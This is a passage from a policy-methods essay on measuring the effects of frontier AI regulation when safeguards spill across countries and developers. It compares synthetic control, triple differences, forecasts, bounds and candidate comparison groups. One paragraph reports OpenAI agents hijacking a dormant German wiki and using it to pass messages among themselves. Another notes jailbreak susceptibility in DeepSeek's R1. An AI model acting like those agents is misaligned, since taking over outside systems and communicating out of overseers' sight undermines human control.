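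If exposure to a rule varied enough between countries, a researcher could extrapolate to the effect of full exposure. Suppose developers bound by the rule supply 90 percent of AI use in some countries and 50 percent in others. After the rule, incidents per million users fall below their earlier trend by 4 more in the first set than in the second. If the effect is proportional to exposure, 40 percentage points of exposure prevent 4 incidents per million users, and full exposure prevents 10. But countries that buy AI from different suppliers also tend to differ in language, income and politics, and any of these could explain the difference of 4 incidents.

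### Giving suspect units less weight

A researcher who isn't sure that a unit is contaminated can reduce its weight instead of dropping it. Fernández-Morales, Oganisian and Lee (2025), in *Bayesian shrinkage priors for penalized synthetic control estimators*, give each comparison unit the score

κ × similarity + (1 − κ) × distance,

where similarity and distance are both relative to the treated unit and the researcher chooses κ between 0 and 1. A low score pulls the unit's weight towards zero. One version of the method does this gradually, and another excludes every unit below a cutoff.

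The method assumes that spillovers fade with distance. In simulations with 50 comparison units, where up to 30 percent were contaminated, the version with a cutoff had the least bias when κ was low. This version excluded about 15 percent of the units, and its bias grew once the contaminated share exceeded that. Scoring units on similarity alone did no better than methods that ignored spillovers, and sometimes did worse.

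Fernández-Morales and colleagues also studied Philadelphia's 2017 tax on sweetened drinks, which sent some shoppers to stores outside the city. When the gradual version put more weight on similarity, it produced a larger estimate of the fall in sales due to the tax, probably because it relied more on neighbouring areas, where the tax had raised sales.

This method is useful when a minority of units is contaminated and the researcher has a good idea which ones. Because developers operate worldwide, nearly all the units may be contaminated to a similar degree, in which case reducing all their weights together achieves little. Excluding them all would remove the comparison group and leave a forecast of the treated unit based mainly on its own previous value.

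### Adding a third difference

The study of web traffic under the GDPR used a triple difference, which can also compare two kinds of AI model in two places. For both the EU and Brazil, a researcher could take the change in incidents involving the advanced models that carry the EU's stricter duties and subtract the change in incidents involving smaller models. Subtracting Brazil's result from the EU's would then remove the effect of any worldwide shock that hit advanced models harder than smaller ones.

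*Three's a crowd* (De Nicolò, Biondi and Mazzocchi, 2026) derives what the triple difference measures when there are spillovers. If the rule also affects the untargeted group in the place that adopts it, but nobody in the other place, the triple difference equals the effect on the targeted group minus the spillover on the untargeted one. Suppose a rule in North prevents 12 incidents with advanced models, and developers reuse some of the safeguards in their small models, which prevents another 4. The estimate is −12 − (−4) = −8.

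De Nicolò and colleagues correct for contamination by splitting the untargeted group into units that the policy may have affected and units that it almost certainly didn't. They applied this method to a special economic zone around the ports of Campania in Italy, which gave tax credits to firms in certain export industries. Transport firms and shipbuilders got no credits but might have gained from the extra trade, while retailers probably gained nothing. The researchers compared these industries with the same industries in Sicily, where a similar zone started later. They estimated that the policy raised employment by 6.8 percent in the targeted industries and by 3.8 percent in the untargeted industries exposed to it. The ordinary triple difference underestimated the effect on the targeted firms.

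The triple difference needs an unexposed group in both countries and no spillovers from one country to the other. A developer with worldwide practices breaks the second condition. If South gets the same safeguards as North, the −8 appears in both countries and the triple difference is −8 − (−8) = 0. De Nicolò and colleagues show that when spillovers cross, the ordinary method gives the right answer only if they happen to cancel out. In their simulations, the triple difference was also biased when spillovers crossed.

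### Forecasting from the past

An evaluator can also use a forecast instead of a comparison group. The evaluator predicts from earlier data how the outcome would have continued without the rule, then subtracts the prediction from what happened. The prediction can come from a straight line through earlier years or from a machine-learning model trained on many units' histories. Because this method uses no other unit's outcomes from after the rule, contamination can't bias it.

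In their July 2026 paper, Celli and colleagues worked out what this approach and comparison-based methods such as difference-in-differences can each estimate if their own assumptions hold.

| Situation | Comparison with other units | Forecast from the past |
|---|---|---|
| No spillovers | Effect on treated units | Effect on treated units |
| Some units exposed, and the researcher knows which | Effect on treated units, spillover, effect on everyone | The same |
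| Some units exposed, but the researcher doesn't know which | None of these | Effect on treated units, effect on everyone |
| All units exposed, to a known degree | Only what direct treatment adds at a given exposure | Effect on treated units, spillover, effect on everyone |
| All units exposed, to an unknown degree | None of these | Effect on treated units, average spillover, effect on everyone |

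Frontier AI rules probably belong in one of the last two rows, where the forecast has a clear advantage.

Using both methods on the same data can reveal the spillover. If the forecast is right, it gives the rule's effect τ. Difference-in-differences gives τ − σ, where σ is the spillover on the comparison group. Subtracting the second from the first leaves

τ − (τ − σ) = σ.

In the earlier case, incidents rose by 8 in North and by 14 in South, and would have risen by 20 in both without the rule. Difference-in-differences estimates the rule's effect on North as −6. A correct forecast of +20 for North gives an effect of −12. Subtracting the first estimate from the second gives −6, the true spillover on South.

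Any error in the forecast also affects the gap. If the researcher had predicted a rise of only 11 in North, the estimated effect would have been −3 and the estimated spillover +3, as if the rule had harmed South. A large gap therefore means either that the comparison group is contaminated or that the forecast is wrong, and the researcher can't tell which from the numbers alone.

### Car thefts in Buenos Aires

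Celli and colleagues tried both methods on a well-known study of policing. After the bombing of a Jewish centre in Buenos Aires in July 1994, the government posted police outside Jewish and Muslim institutions. The data cover 876 blocks, 37 of which had police protection. Compared with blocks more than two blocks away, protected blocks had 0.035 fewer car thefts each in August and 0.055 fewer in September. The forecast gave reductions of 0.049 and 0.046.

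The forecasts for the unprotected blocks suggest contamination, even though the two methods' near agreement about the protected blocks suggests little. Blocks more than two blocks from a protected one averaged 0.041 more thefts than predicted in August and 0.030 more in September. Averaged over all 876 blocks, the forecasts imply that the policy increased car theft, while the comparison-based estimates imply a small reduction that chance could explain.

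Celli and colleagues take the increase as a sign that thieves moved to unprotected streets, but it seems too large for that to be the whole explanation. Multiplying their August estimates by the number of blocks gives about 7 fewer thefts in and next to the protected blocks and about 33 more elsewhere. Thieves who merely moved within the area would not have stolen more cars than before. Police may have left other streets to guard these buildings, thieves may have come in from other neighbourhoods, or car theft may have risen across the city that August. The researchers' check on the last month before the police arrived found little sign of forecast error, but the data began only in April, so the forecasts were based on just four months of data.

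### What a forecast must get right

The forecast assumes that nobody reacts to the rule before the forecast begins, that nothing except the rule changes the process behind the outcome, and that the past contains enough information to predict the future closely. Celli and colleagues find the last two assumptions more plausible over short periods, and their Buenos Aires estimates cover only two months.

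Patterns in AI incidents are far from stable, because models and the ways people use them change quickly. A forecast based on incidents before July 2026 would have had no precedent for the break-in at Hugging Face.

Forecasts from a short record can differ widely, even when the data look regular. Suppose yearly incidents were 5, 10 and 20 before a rule and 32 in the year after it. A researcher who expects the doubling to continue predicts 40 and concludes that the rule prevented 8 incidents. A researcher who fits a straight line predicts about 27 and concludes that the rule caused about 5. Three years of data are too few to show which curve is right, and a new generation of models could make both forecasts wrong.

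Early preparation for a rule shortens the usable record further. When people can see a rule coming, Celli and colleagues advise ending the data at the last point before anyone could have responded. Negotiators agreed on the AI Act in December 2023, only about a year after ChatGPT's release. A cautious forecaster would therefore have to predict incidents in late 2026 from data that end almost three years earlier. Ending the data later would give a better record of recent models, but it would include the effects of developers' preparations for the Act.

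### Bounds on the effect

If no method gives a single credible number, an evaluator can report a range. Let D be the difference-in-differences estimate. Since D = τ(1 − s), the rule's effect is

τ = D / (1 − s).

Suppose the treated group had 2 fewer incidents than the comparison group after allowing for earlier differences, so D is −2. If the evaluator can defend a pass-through share between 0 and 0.8, the effect is between −2 and −10.

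| Pass-through share s | Effect implied by a difference of −2 |
|---|---|
| 0 | −2 |
| 0.5 | −4 |
| 0.8 | −10 |
| 0.9 | −20 |
| 0.99 | −200 |
| 1 | No limit |

As s approaches 1, small differences in its assumed value greatly change the estimated effect. At s = 1, the expected difference between the groups is zero regardless of the size of the effect. The observed −2 would then have to come from chance or from trends that differed for other reasons, and the data would be consistent with an effect of any size.

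D is also statistically uncertain. If its confidence interval runs from −3.5 to −0.5, the effect could be anywhere from −0.5 (if D is −0.5 and s is 0) to −17.5 (if D is −3.5 and s is 0.8). The smaller estimate assumes that s isn't negative. If the rule pushed some risk into the comparison group and s were −0.5, a D of −2 would imply an effect of only about −1.3.

The range is only as reliable as the evidence for the limits on s. A ceiling of 0.8 might be reasonable for staff review of suspicious conversations, but it would be hard to defend for tests on a model that everyone shares. Even for web tracking, which websites can easily vary by country, one comparison of European and American users implied a share of about 0.99.

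Some evaluators may find it easier to set limits on the trend. Suppose North's incidents rose by 8 and South's by 14, and experts agree that both would have risen by 14 to 26 without the rule. The effect on North is then between −6 and −18, and s is between 0 and 0.67. Any assumption about s implies one about the trend, so an evaluator should check that both are believable.

The outcome sometimes limits how large a rule's effect could be. If developers now test 70 percent of their releases for dangerous abilities, a rule can't have raised that share by more than 70 percentage points, even if s is 1. Counts of incidents have no such limit, because we don't know how many incidents there would have been without the rule.

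Cao and Dowd ask how large an overlooked spillover would have to be to overturn a result. They estimated that California's tax had reduced yearly sales by 19 packs per person after eleven years. A missed spillover in one other state could explain that away only if it were much larger than 27 packs, the largest spillover they found anywhere. For the second year, they estimated an increase of about 4 packs, and a missed spillover of 17 packs in the most influential state could account for all of it. In the AI example, the effect could be zero only if the rule had caused 2 extra incidents in the comparison group, and an evaluator can look for evidence of that.

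### Asking about the whole world

The evaluator can also change the question, from what the rule did in the places it binds to what it did everywhere. Spillovers then count as part of the answer. If p is the share of the world's users who live under the rule, the average effect per user is

pτ + (1 − p)σ.

Suppose 10 percent of users live under a rule that prevents 12 incidents per million users among them and 6 per million among users elsewhere. The worldwide effect is 0.1 × (−12) + 0.9 × (−6) = −6.6 per million, and 82 percent of the benefit goes to users elsewhere. The worldwide effect also includes the effects of companies and governments copying the rule, so estimating it doesn't require tracing who copied whom.

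However, every country and developer counts as treated under this question. That leaves no untreated group from the same period, so the estimate has to come from a forecast or from assumptions about s. The bounds are also wider. If the two groups are of equal size, the difference between them is −2, and s is between 0 and 0.8, the combined effect ranges from −2 to −18.

In Celli and colleagues' simulation of American counties, comparison-based estimates of the average effect on all counties were typically within about 0.02 of the true 0.77 when the researcher knew exactly which counties were unaffected. The machine-learning forecasts were right on average but much less precise, with a single estimate typically off by about 0.55. Using all 3,109 counties instead of only the 200 treated ones barely reduced this error, because the simulation gave every county the same random shock in each period.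 Comparing counties subtracts that shock, whereas a forecast-based estimate includes it in the policy's effect. For AI, a new and more capable generation of models would be such a shock, and collecting data from more countries would not remove it.

A worldwide forecast also can't easily separate one law's effect from another's. If there are fewer serious incidents in 2027 than a forecast based on earlier years predicted, SB 53, the Commission's new power to fine, the American export controls and the Hugging Face break-in could each have contributed. A researcher could attribute the whole gap to the AI rules together, but would still have to rule out the break-in as a cause.

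## Which comparison groups remain for frontier AI rules

A good comparison group must be unaffected by the rule, yet similar enough to the developers under it that both groups would have changed in the same way without it. These two requirements are hard to meet together in frontier AI. The developers most like OpenAI sell in the same markets, hire the same people and read the same safety frameworks, so a rule that applies to OpenAI probably affects them too. Developers that the rule hasn't affected tend to be smaller, or to work in another country under other laws.

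Suppose a developer's incidents would have risen by 20 without a rule, but the rule prevents 12 of them, so they rise by 8. A close rival not covered by the rule would also have had 20 more incidents, but it copies some of the safeguards and has only 11 more. A distant developer copies none of the safeguards, but its incidents also rise by 11 because it has fewer users. Comparing the regulated developer with either one gives 8 − 11 = −3. Both comparisons understate the true effect of −12, for different reasons, but an evaluator who tried both might take their agreement as confirmation.

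### Developers just below a threshold

When a law applies above a fixed threshold, economists often compare units just above it with units just below it, a method called regression discontinuity. SB 53, for example, imposes duties on a developer whose largest model took 1.1 × 10²⁶ operations to train but not on one whose largest model took 0.9 × 10²⁶, though the two could otherwise be very similar.

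There are hardly any such pairs. In a rough estimate on its blog, the compliance software company Secure Privacy puts 5 to 15 providers worldwide above the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ operations. Even 15 is too few, because if their largest models were spread evenly on a logarithmic scale from 10²⁵ to 10²⁷ operations, only about two would be within a factor of two of the threshold.

Outsiders often can't tell which side of a compute threshold a developer is on. Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) scored 13 companies on how much they disclose in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* and found that training compute was among the things the companies disclosed least. AI21 Labs disclosed its training compute in 2024 but not in 2025.

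The EU's threshold isn't sharp either. WilmerHale's *Navigating Generative AI Under the European Union's Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) explains that the Commission can change it and can move a model into the stricter tier on other grounds, such as its reach in the EU market. A provider above the threshold can argue that its model poses no systemic risk. Developers can also stay below the threshold by training a little less.

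A developer just below a threshold will probably cross it with its next model, so it has good reason to start writing a safety framework now. The same is true of revenue thresholds, because a company with $450 million in revenue this year may have $600 million next year. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) lists which companies to cover among the decisions California faces as it implements SB 53. Uncertainty about who will be covered gives companies near the threshold another reason to prepare.

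At best, a threshold comparison measures the added effect of the heavier duties on developers near the threshold. It can't measure the whole law's effect, because the EU still requires documentation for general-purpose models below 10²⁵ operations, and SB 53 requires even the smaller developers it covers to report incidents.

### Developers that Europe can hardly reach

Chinese developers of open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, are the best candidates for a comparison group that EU rules have barely touched. The AI Act does cover them on paper. According to Freshfields, the Commission's examples of how a model reaches the EU market include release through a public repository. *Why we have six months to regulate the AI that Europe isn't building*, a 2026 article from the Brussels think tank CEPS, adds that foreign developers must appoint an authorised representative and that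 open-source models lose their exemptions once they pose systemic risk.

CEPS argues that enforcement is a separate issue. Authorities in 13 jurisdictions investigated the Chinese company DeepSeek after it launched its chatbot in January 2025. Italy banned the app on data protection grounds within 72 hours, but people could still download the model weights from Hugging Face and elsewhere.

Evidence from one of the Act's duties supports CEPS. Providers must publish a summary of their training data. *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026), by the Irish research group AI Accountability Lab, reports finding a summary from only one Chinese provider, MiniMax, and none from DeepSeek, Alibaba, Tencent or Huawei.

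These developers resemble the leading American ones in some ways. CEPS cites a Stanford report that put the best closed model only 3.3 percent ahead of the best open one on a popular leaderboard. But Chinese developers also have to follow China's AI rules and deal with American limits on chip sales, and a developer that gives away its weights can't monitor what people do with them. CEPS also cites a finding that DeepSeek's R1 model was highly susceptible to jailbreaks, prompts that get around a model's safeguards. R1 came out about six months before the Act's duties applied, so only a change since then in the gap between DeepSeek and OpenAI could be an effect of the Act.

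Criminals whom OpenAI blocks because of the Act can switch to a Chinese model, which would make the comparison overstate what the Act achieved.

Chinese developers have been nearly untreated, but that may be changing. Borak (2026), in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, reported that the Commission had written to more than 30 companies in the US, Europe and Asia. An evaluator could limit the comparison to the year before August 2026, but the Commission couldn't fine anyone then, so American developers were only lightly treated too.

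The Act formally binds both groups, so comparing them can show what enforcement adds where the EU can enforce it. The comparison is useful to a government deciding how much to spend on its regulator, though it doesn't measure the Act's full effect.

### Companies that did not sign the Code

Researchers have compared signatories of the EU Code of Practice with non-signatories at least twice and found small differences. In the transparency index, signatories scored 11.2 points higher on a 100-point scale. IBM, which signed, scored 95, and without IBM the gap falls to about 4 points.

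*MÖVE* (2026), a German benchmark of language models for the public sector, scored the documentation of 39 models. Signatories' models averaged 27.6 and the rest 26.3. Signatories did better at explaining how to use and deploy a model (63.0 against 46.8 percent), but worse on training data (45.1 against 51.2 percent) and on computing power and energy (5.6 against 16.7 percent). A plausible reason for the lower scores is that more of the non-signatories' models were open-weight, and releasing weights means documenting more about the model. Four companies made all 18 of the signatories' models, so the sample is smaller than it looks.

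Neither study can measure the effect of the Act, because it binds non-signatories too. The studies also can't cleanly measure the effect of signing, because companies chose whether to sign, and those that already documented their models well had less to lose by signing.

### Models that stay inside the company

A developer's unreleased models may be the closest match to its released ones, since the same staff build them with the same methods. They also matter for safety. According to *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026), OpenAI's own report on the Hugging Face break-in found that an internal research model played the broadest confirmed role. If the Act bound only released models, an evaluator with access to company records could check whether developers take less care with unreleased ones.

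Lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers internal models. Weil's *Are you a GPAI model provider* advises that it generally doesn't, provided the model isn't essential to a product or service and doesn't affect individuals' rights. Pistillo (2025), in *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*, reviews the arguments on both sides and proposes a broader reading, in which the Act covers AI that a company puts to its own use in the EU, except AI that it builds and uses solely for scientific research. Andrš likewise warns companies not to assume that a model is exempt because they never released it.

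If a developer releases a model, the Act's duties apply to the model's entire development. OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for six months before releasing it, and under today's rules those six months would count as treated. This leaves only research models that a company never releases as the untreated group.

SB 53 does cover internal use, so these models can't serve as a comparison group for California's law. It also makes them harder to use as a comparison group for the EU's law, because a developer may be handling them more carefully because of California's.

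Outsiders couldn't make this comparison anyway. Large developers must send summaries of their internal-use risk assessments to California's Office of Emergency Services, but the summaries are confidential, according to a California State Assembly analysis. The law's text, as published by Counsel Stack, also exempts them from public records requests. A regulator could make the comparison and publish the result without naming the companies, although there are so few that readers might guess which is which.

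### The same developer in two regions or two periods

When a developer offers a feature in only one region, researchers can compare regions to study how it affects users, but they learn little about dangers in the model that the regions share. GovAI's release data can help researchers find such cases.

Comparing a developer with its own past avoids contamination from other developers, but it mixes the policy's effect with everything else that changed, including how researchers measure the outcome. The average score in the transparency index fell from 58 in 2024 to about 41 in 2025, the year the EU's transparency duties began to apply. Mistral, which signed the Code, fell by 37 points, and Meta, which refused, fell by 29. Wan and colleagues had rewritten many of the indicators and scored a different set of companies, so these declines don't show that the Act made companies more secretive.

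The earlier period must also end before anyone expected the rule. Moses (2026), in *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*, notes that California doesn't require developers to undergo audits. But in September 2026 Governor Newsom told state agencies to draw up recommendations on mandatory independent verification, auditors placed inside companies and emergency shutdown. If an audit law follows, researchers evaluating it should use a baseline from before that month. They could reconstruct some of it from old system cards, which often mention outside testers.

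The table compares these groups, along with the option of using practices that no law requires.

| Comparison group | Exposure to the rule | Similarity to the treated group | Question it can answer | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers just below a threshold | Moderate, since they expect to cross it | High | What the heavier duties add near the line | Very few developers |
| Chinese and open-weight developers | Low until August 2026, perhaps rising since | Fairly close in capability, but different in law and business | What EU enforcement adds | Different trends, and misuse may move to them |
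| Companies that did not sign the Code | Full, because the Act still binds them | Mixed | Whether signatories behave differently | Companies chose whether to sign |
| Models kept for internal use | Disputed in the EU, full in California | Very high | Whether developers take less care with unreleased models | Outsiders can't see the results |
| Features withheld from one region | Low for the feature, full for the shared model | High | How the feature affects users | Shows little about the model's dangers |
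| The same developer before the rule | None, if the baseline is early enough | High at first, but fades within a year or two | Whether practice changed when the rule arrived | Many other things changed too |
| Practices that no law requires, at the same developers | Low to moderate | High, with the same companies and years | Whether a duty changed what developers do worldwide | Norms can spread to these practices too |

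### Comparing requirements instead of jurisdictions

The last row, which compares different practices at the same developers, is the most promising. Each regime requires some practices that the others don't, and no regime requires every sensible precaution. If developers adopt the required practices faster than similar ones that no law requires, the law is a likely reason. Worldwide compliance doesn't bias this comparison, because it isn't between countries.

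An evaluator wouldn't have to start from scratch, because METR's template for safety frameworks marks whether each element comes from EU rules, SB 53 or neither. Suppose that 2 of 10 developers follow a certain practice before a law requires it, and 8 do afterwards. Over the same period, the number following a comparable practice that no law requires goes from 3 to 4. The estimate is

(8 − 2) − (4 − 3) = 5,

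so the law led five developers to adopt the required practice. This assumes that both practices would otherwise have spread equally fast and that the law had no effect on the second one.

Norms could break the second assumption. A developer that hires a compliance team for EU rules may become more careful in general. If that is why the one extra developer adopted the unrequired practice, the law actually led six developers to adopt the required practice, and the estimate is too low. The estimate can also be too high if a company moves staff from voluntary work to compulsory work. If two developers would have adopted the unrequired practice without the law, and one dropped the plan to save money for compliance, the law led only four developers to adopt the required practice.

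Legislators also don't choose requirements at random. SB 53 required safety frameworks when the main developers already had them, and such frameworks might have kept spreading without a law. Comparing their spread with that of a less popular practice would overstate the law's effect. If legislators instead require something companies have refused to do, the comparison will understate the effect.

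Timing helps guard against these errors. Practices that only the EU requires should spread around August 2025 or August 2026, and those that only California requires around January 2026. If general alarm about AI caused the change, both kinds should spread at the same time. This check will become harder as other regimes adopt the same duties, as is already happening with SB 53's duties in New York and Illinois.

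Reports that go only to a regulator are a good test of whether developers extend a duty worldwide. Under the Code, signatories have two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure and five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach. They have little reason to send the same report to the Brazilian government, so s is probably close to zero for this duty. A country without such a duty would then be a sound comparison for studying how much regulators know, but not how many incidents happen.

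A case from 2026 shows how even this duty could spread. OpenAI's agents took over a dormant German wiki for two months and wrote roughly 18,000 posts, using the site to pass messages to one another. TNW's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* says the Commission confirmed receiving a report but wouldn't say when OpenAI had sent it. OpenAI also promised a framework for disclosing such incidents. If it makes those disclosures public, Brazilians will learn about incidents that OpenAI might otherwise have reported only to Brussels. It would be hard to tell how much of this disclosure was due to the Act, because outside researchers had found the wiki and OpenAI was already under pressure to explain itself.

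Evaluators can study these reports only if regulators publish at least the number received from each developer. Even then, the number could fall for legal reasons. Bastians and Herbosch (2026) argue in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the Act required OpenAI to report the Hugging Face break-in but may not cover future incidents.

### A worked design for the training-data summary

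The training data summary that the EU requires developers to publish is easier to study, because anyone can read it, while developers meet most of the Act's other duties confidentially. It follows the same timetable as the Act's other duties for general-purpose models. Mondaq's *European Commission Releases Mandatory Template for Public Disclosure of AI Training Data* gives the dates as 2 August 2025 for new models, 2 August 2026 for the start of enforcement, and 2 August 2027 for older models.

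Comparing countries would be pointless for the EU rule that requires providers of general-purpose AI models to publish a summary of their training content. Slaughter and May's *Just in time EU AI Office publishes template* explains that the summary must appear on the provider's website and on all of the model's public distribution channels, so it is as available outside the EU as inside.

The units would be developers, for instance 12 that offered general-purpose models in the EU both before and after August 2025. The evaluator would score all their models and then average the scores for each developer, because one legal team probably handles all of a company's summaries.

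The outcome would be the share of items on two checklists that a developer publishes within 60 days of releasing a model. One checklist would hold ten items from the EU's template, such as the names of the developer's crawlers and the websites they scraped. The other would hold ten items that no law requires a developer to publish, such as the instructions it gives people hired to write training data, and how far that data overlaps with the tests used to grade the model. Wan and colleagues already score these two items. The first list should leave out anything that California's separate training-data law, AB 2013, has also required since January 2026, such as whether the developer used synthetic data.

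The evaluator would compare three years of releases, using archived web pages to score the earlier ones. These results are invented.

| Models released in the year to | EU duty | Required items made public | Unrequired items made public |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 August 2025 | None yet | 15% | 20% |
| 1 August 2026 | In force, no fines | 20% | 21% |
| 1 August 2027 | In force, with fines | 55% | 25% |

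The estimated effect is (20 − 15) − (21 − 20) = 4 percentage points in the second year and (55 − 15) − (25 − 20) = 35 points by the third, so nearly all of it came after the power to fine began.

Pass-through to the unrequired items is probably low, perhaps between 0 and 0.2. Wan and colleagues suggest that the largest developers want to avoid a very low transparency score but have little incentive to earn a high one, so they are unlikely to disclose much beyond what is required. If s is 0.2, the true effect would be 35 / 0.8, or about 44 points.

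With 12 developers, the evaluator can also count how many improved more on the required items than on the others. If the duty made no difference and each developer was equally likely to improve more on either set of items, ten or more would improve more on the required items only 1.9 percent of the time. Nine or more would do so 7.3 percent of the time, so a count of nine isn't convincing.

Models released before August 2025 offer a second test, because their developers have until August 2027 to publish summaries. If the law is the main reason developers publish them, few summaries for these models should appear until shortly before the deadline, and then many should appear at once. If publishing summaries has become a norm, many should appear well before then.

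The evaluator should decide in advance what would count against the rule. A reasonable standard is that the duty has failed if, by August 2027, the required items haven't risen at least 10 points more than the unrequired ones, and summaries for older models haven't increased around their deadline. If both checklists rose by 40 points, the estimated effect would be zero, but the duty might still have caused both increases. A sudden rise on both lists in August 2026 would suggest that the duty was the cause, while a gradual rise would suggest a general norm.

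The evidence so far suggests that many developers waited for enforcement. In December 2025, Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* (2025) reported no meaningful summaries for OpenAI's GPT-5, Google's Gemini 3 or Mistral's newest models, all released after the duty to publish them began. ADAPT Centre's *New Findings from a Mozilla-funded project at the AI Accountability Lab* counted only four providers with summaries in early 2026, all with small or open-source models. By 7 August the Lab had found 39 summaries and thought 20 were missing. Its tracker, *GPAI Training Transparency*, later listed 80 summaries as found and 46 as missing.

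The number of summaries roughly doubled between those two counts, but the share found fell slightly, from 39 of 59 (66 percent) to 80 of 126 (63 percent). These shares are rough because one summary can cover several models. Some of the increase in the number of summaries may come from better searching, since the Lab had trouble finding the documents.

The summaries improved less in content than in number. The Lab graded them with a method from *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026). In August most got a C for transparency and between C− and D for usefulness, and no provider had named the specific websites it crawled, although the template calls for them. An evaluator who only counted summaries would conclude that the duty was working well, but one who graded them with this method might find much less improvement. Before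 crediting the Act with any improvement, the evaluator would also have to score the same models on the items the Act does not require.
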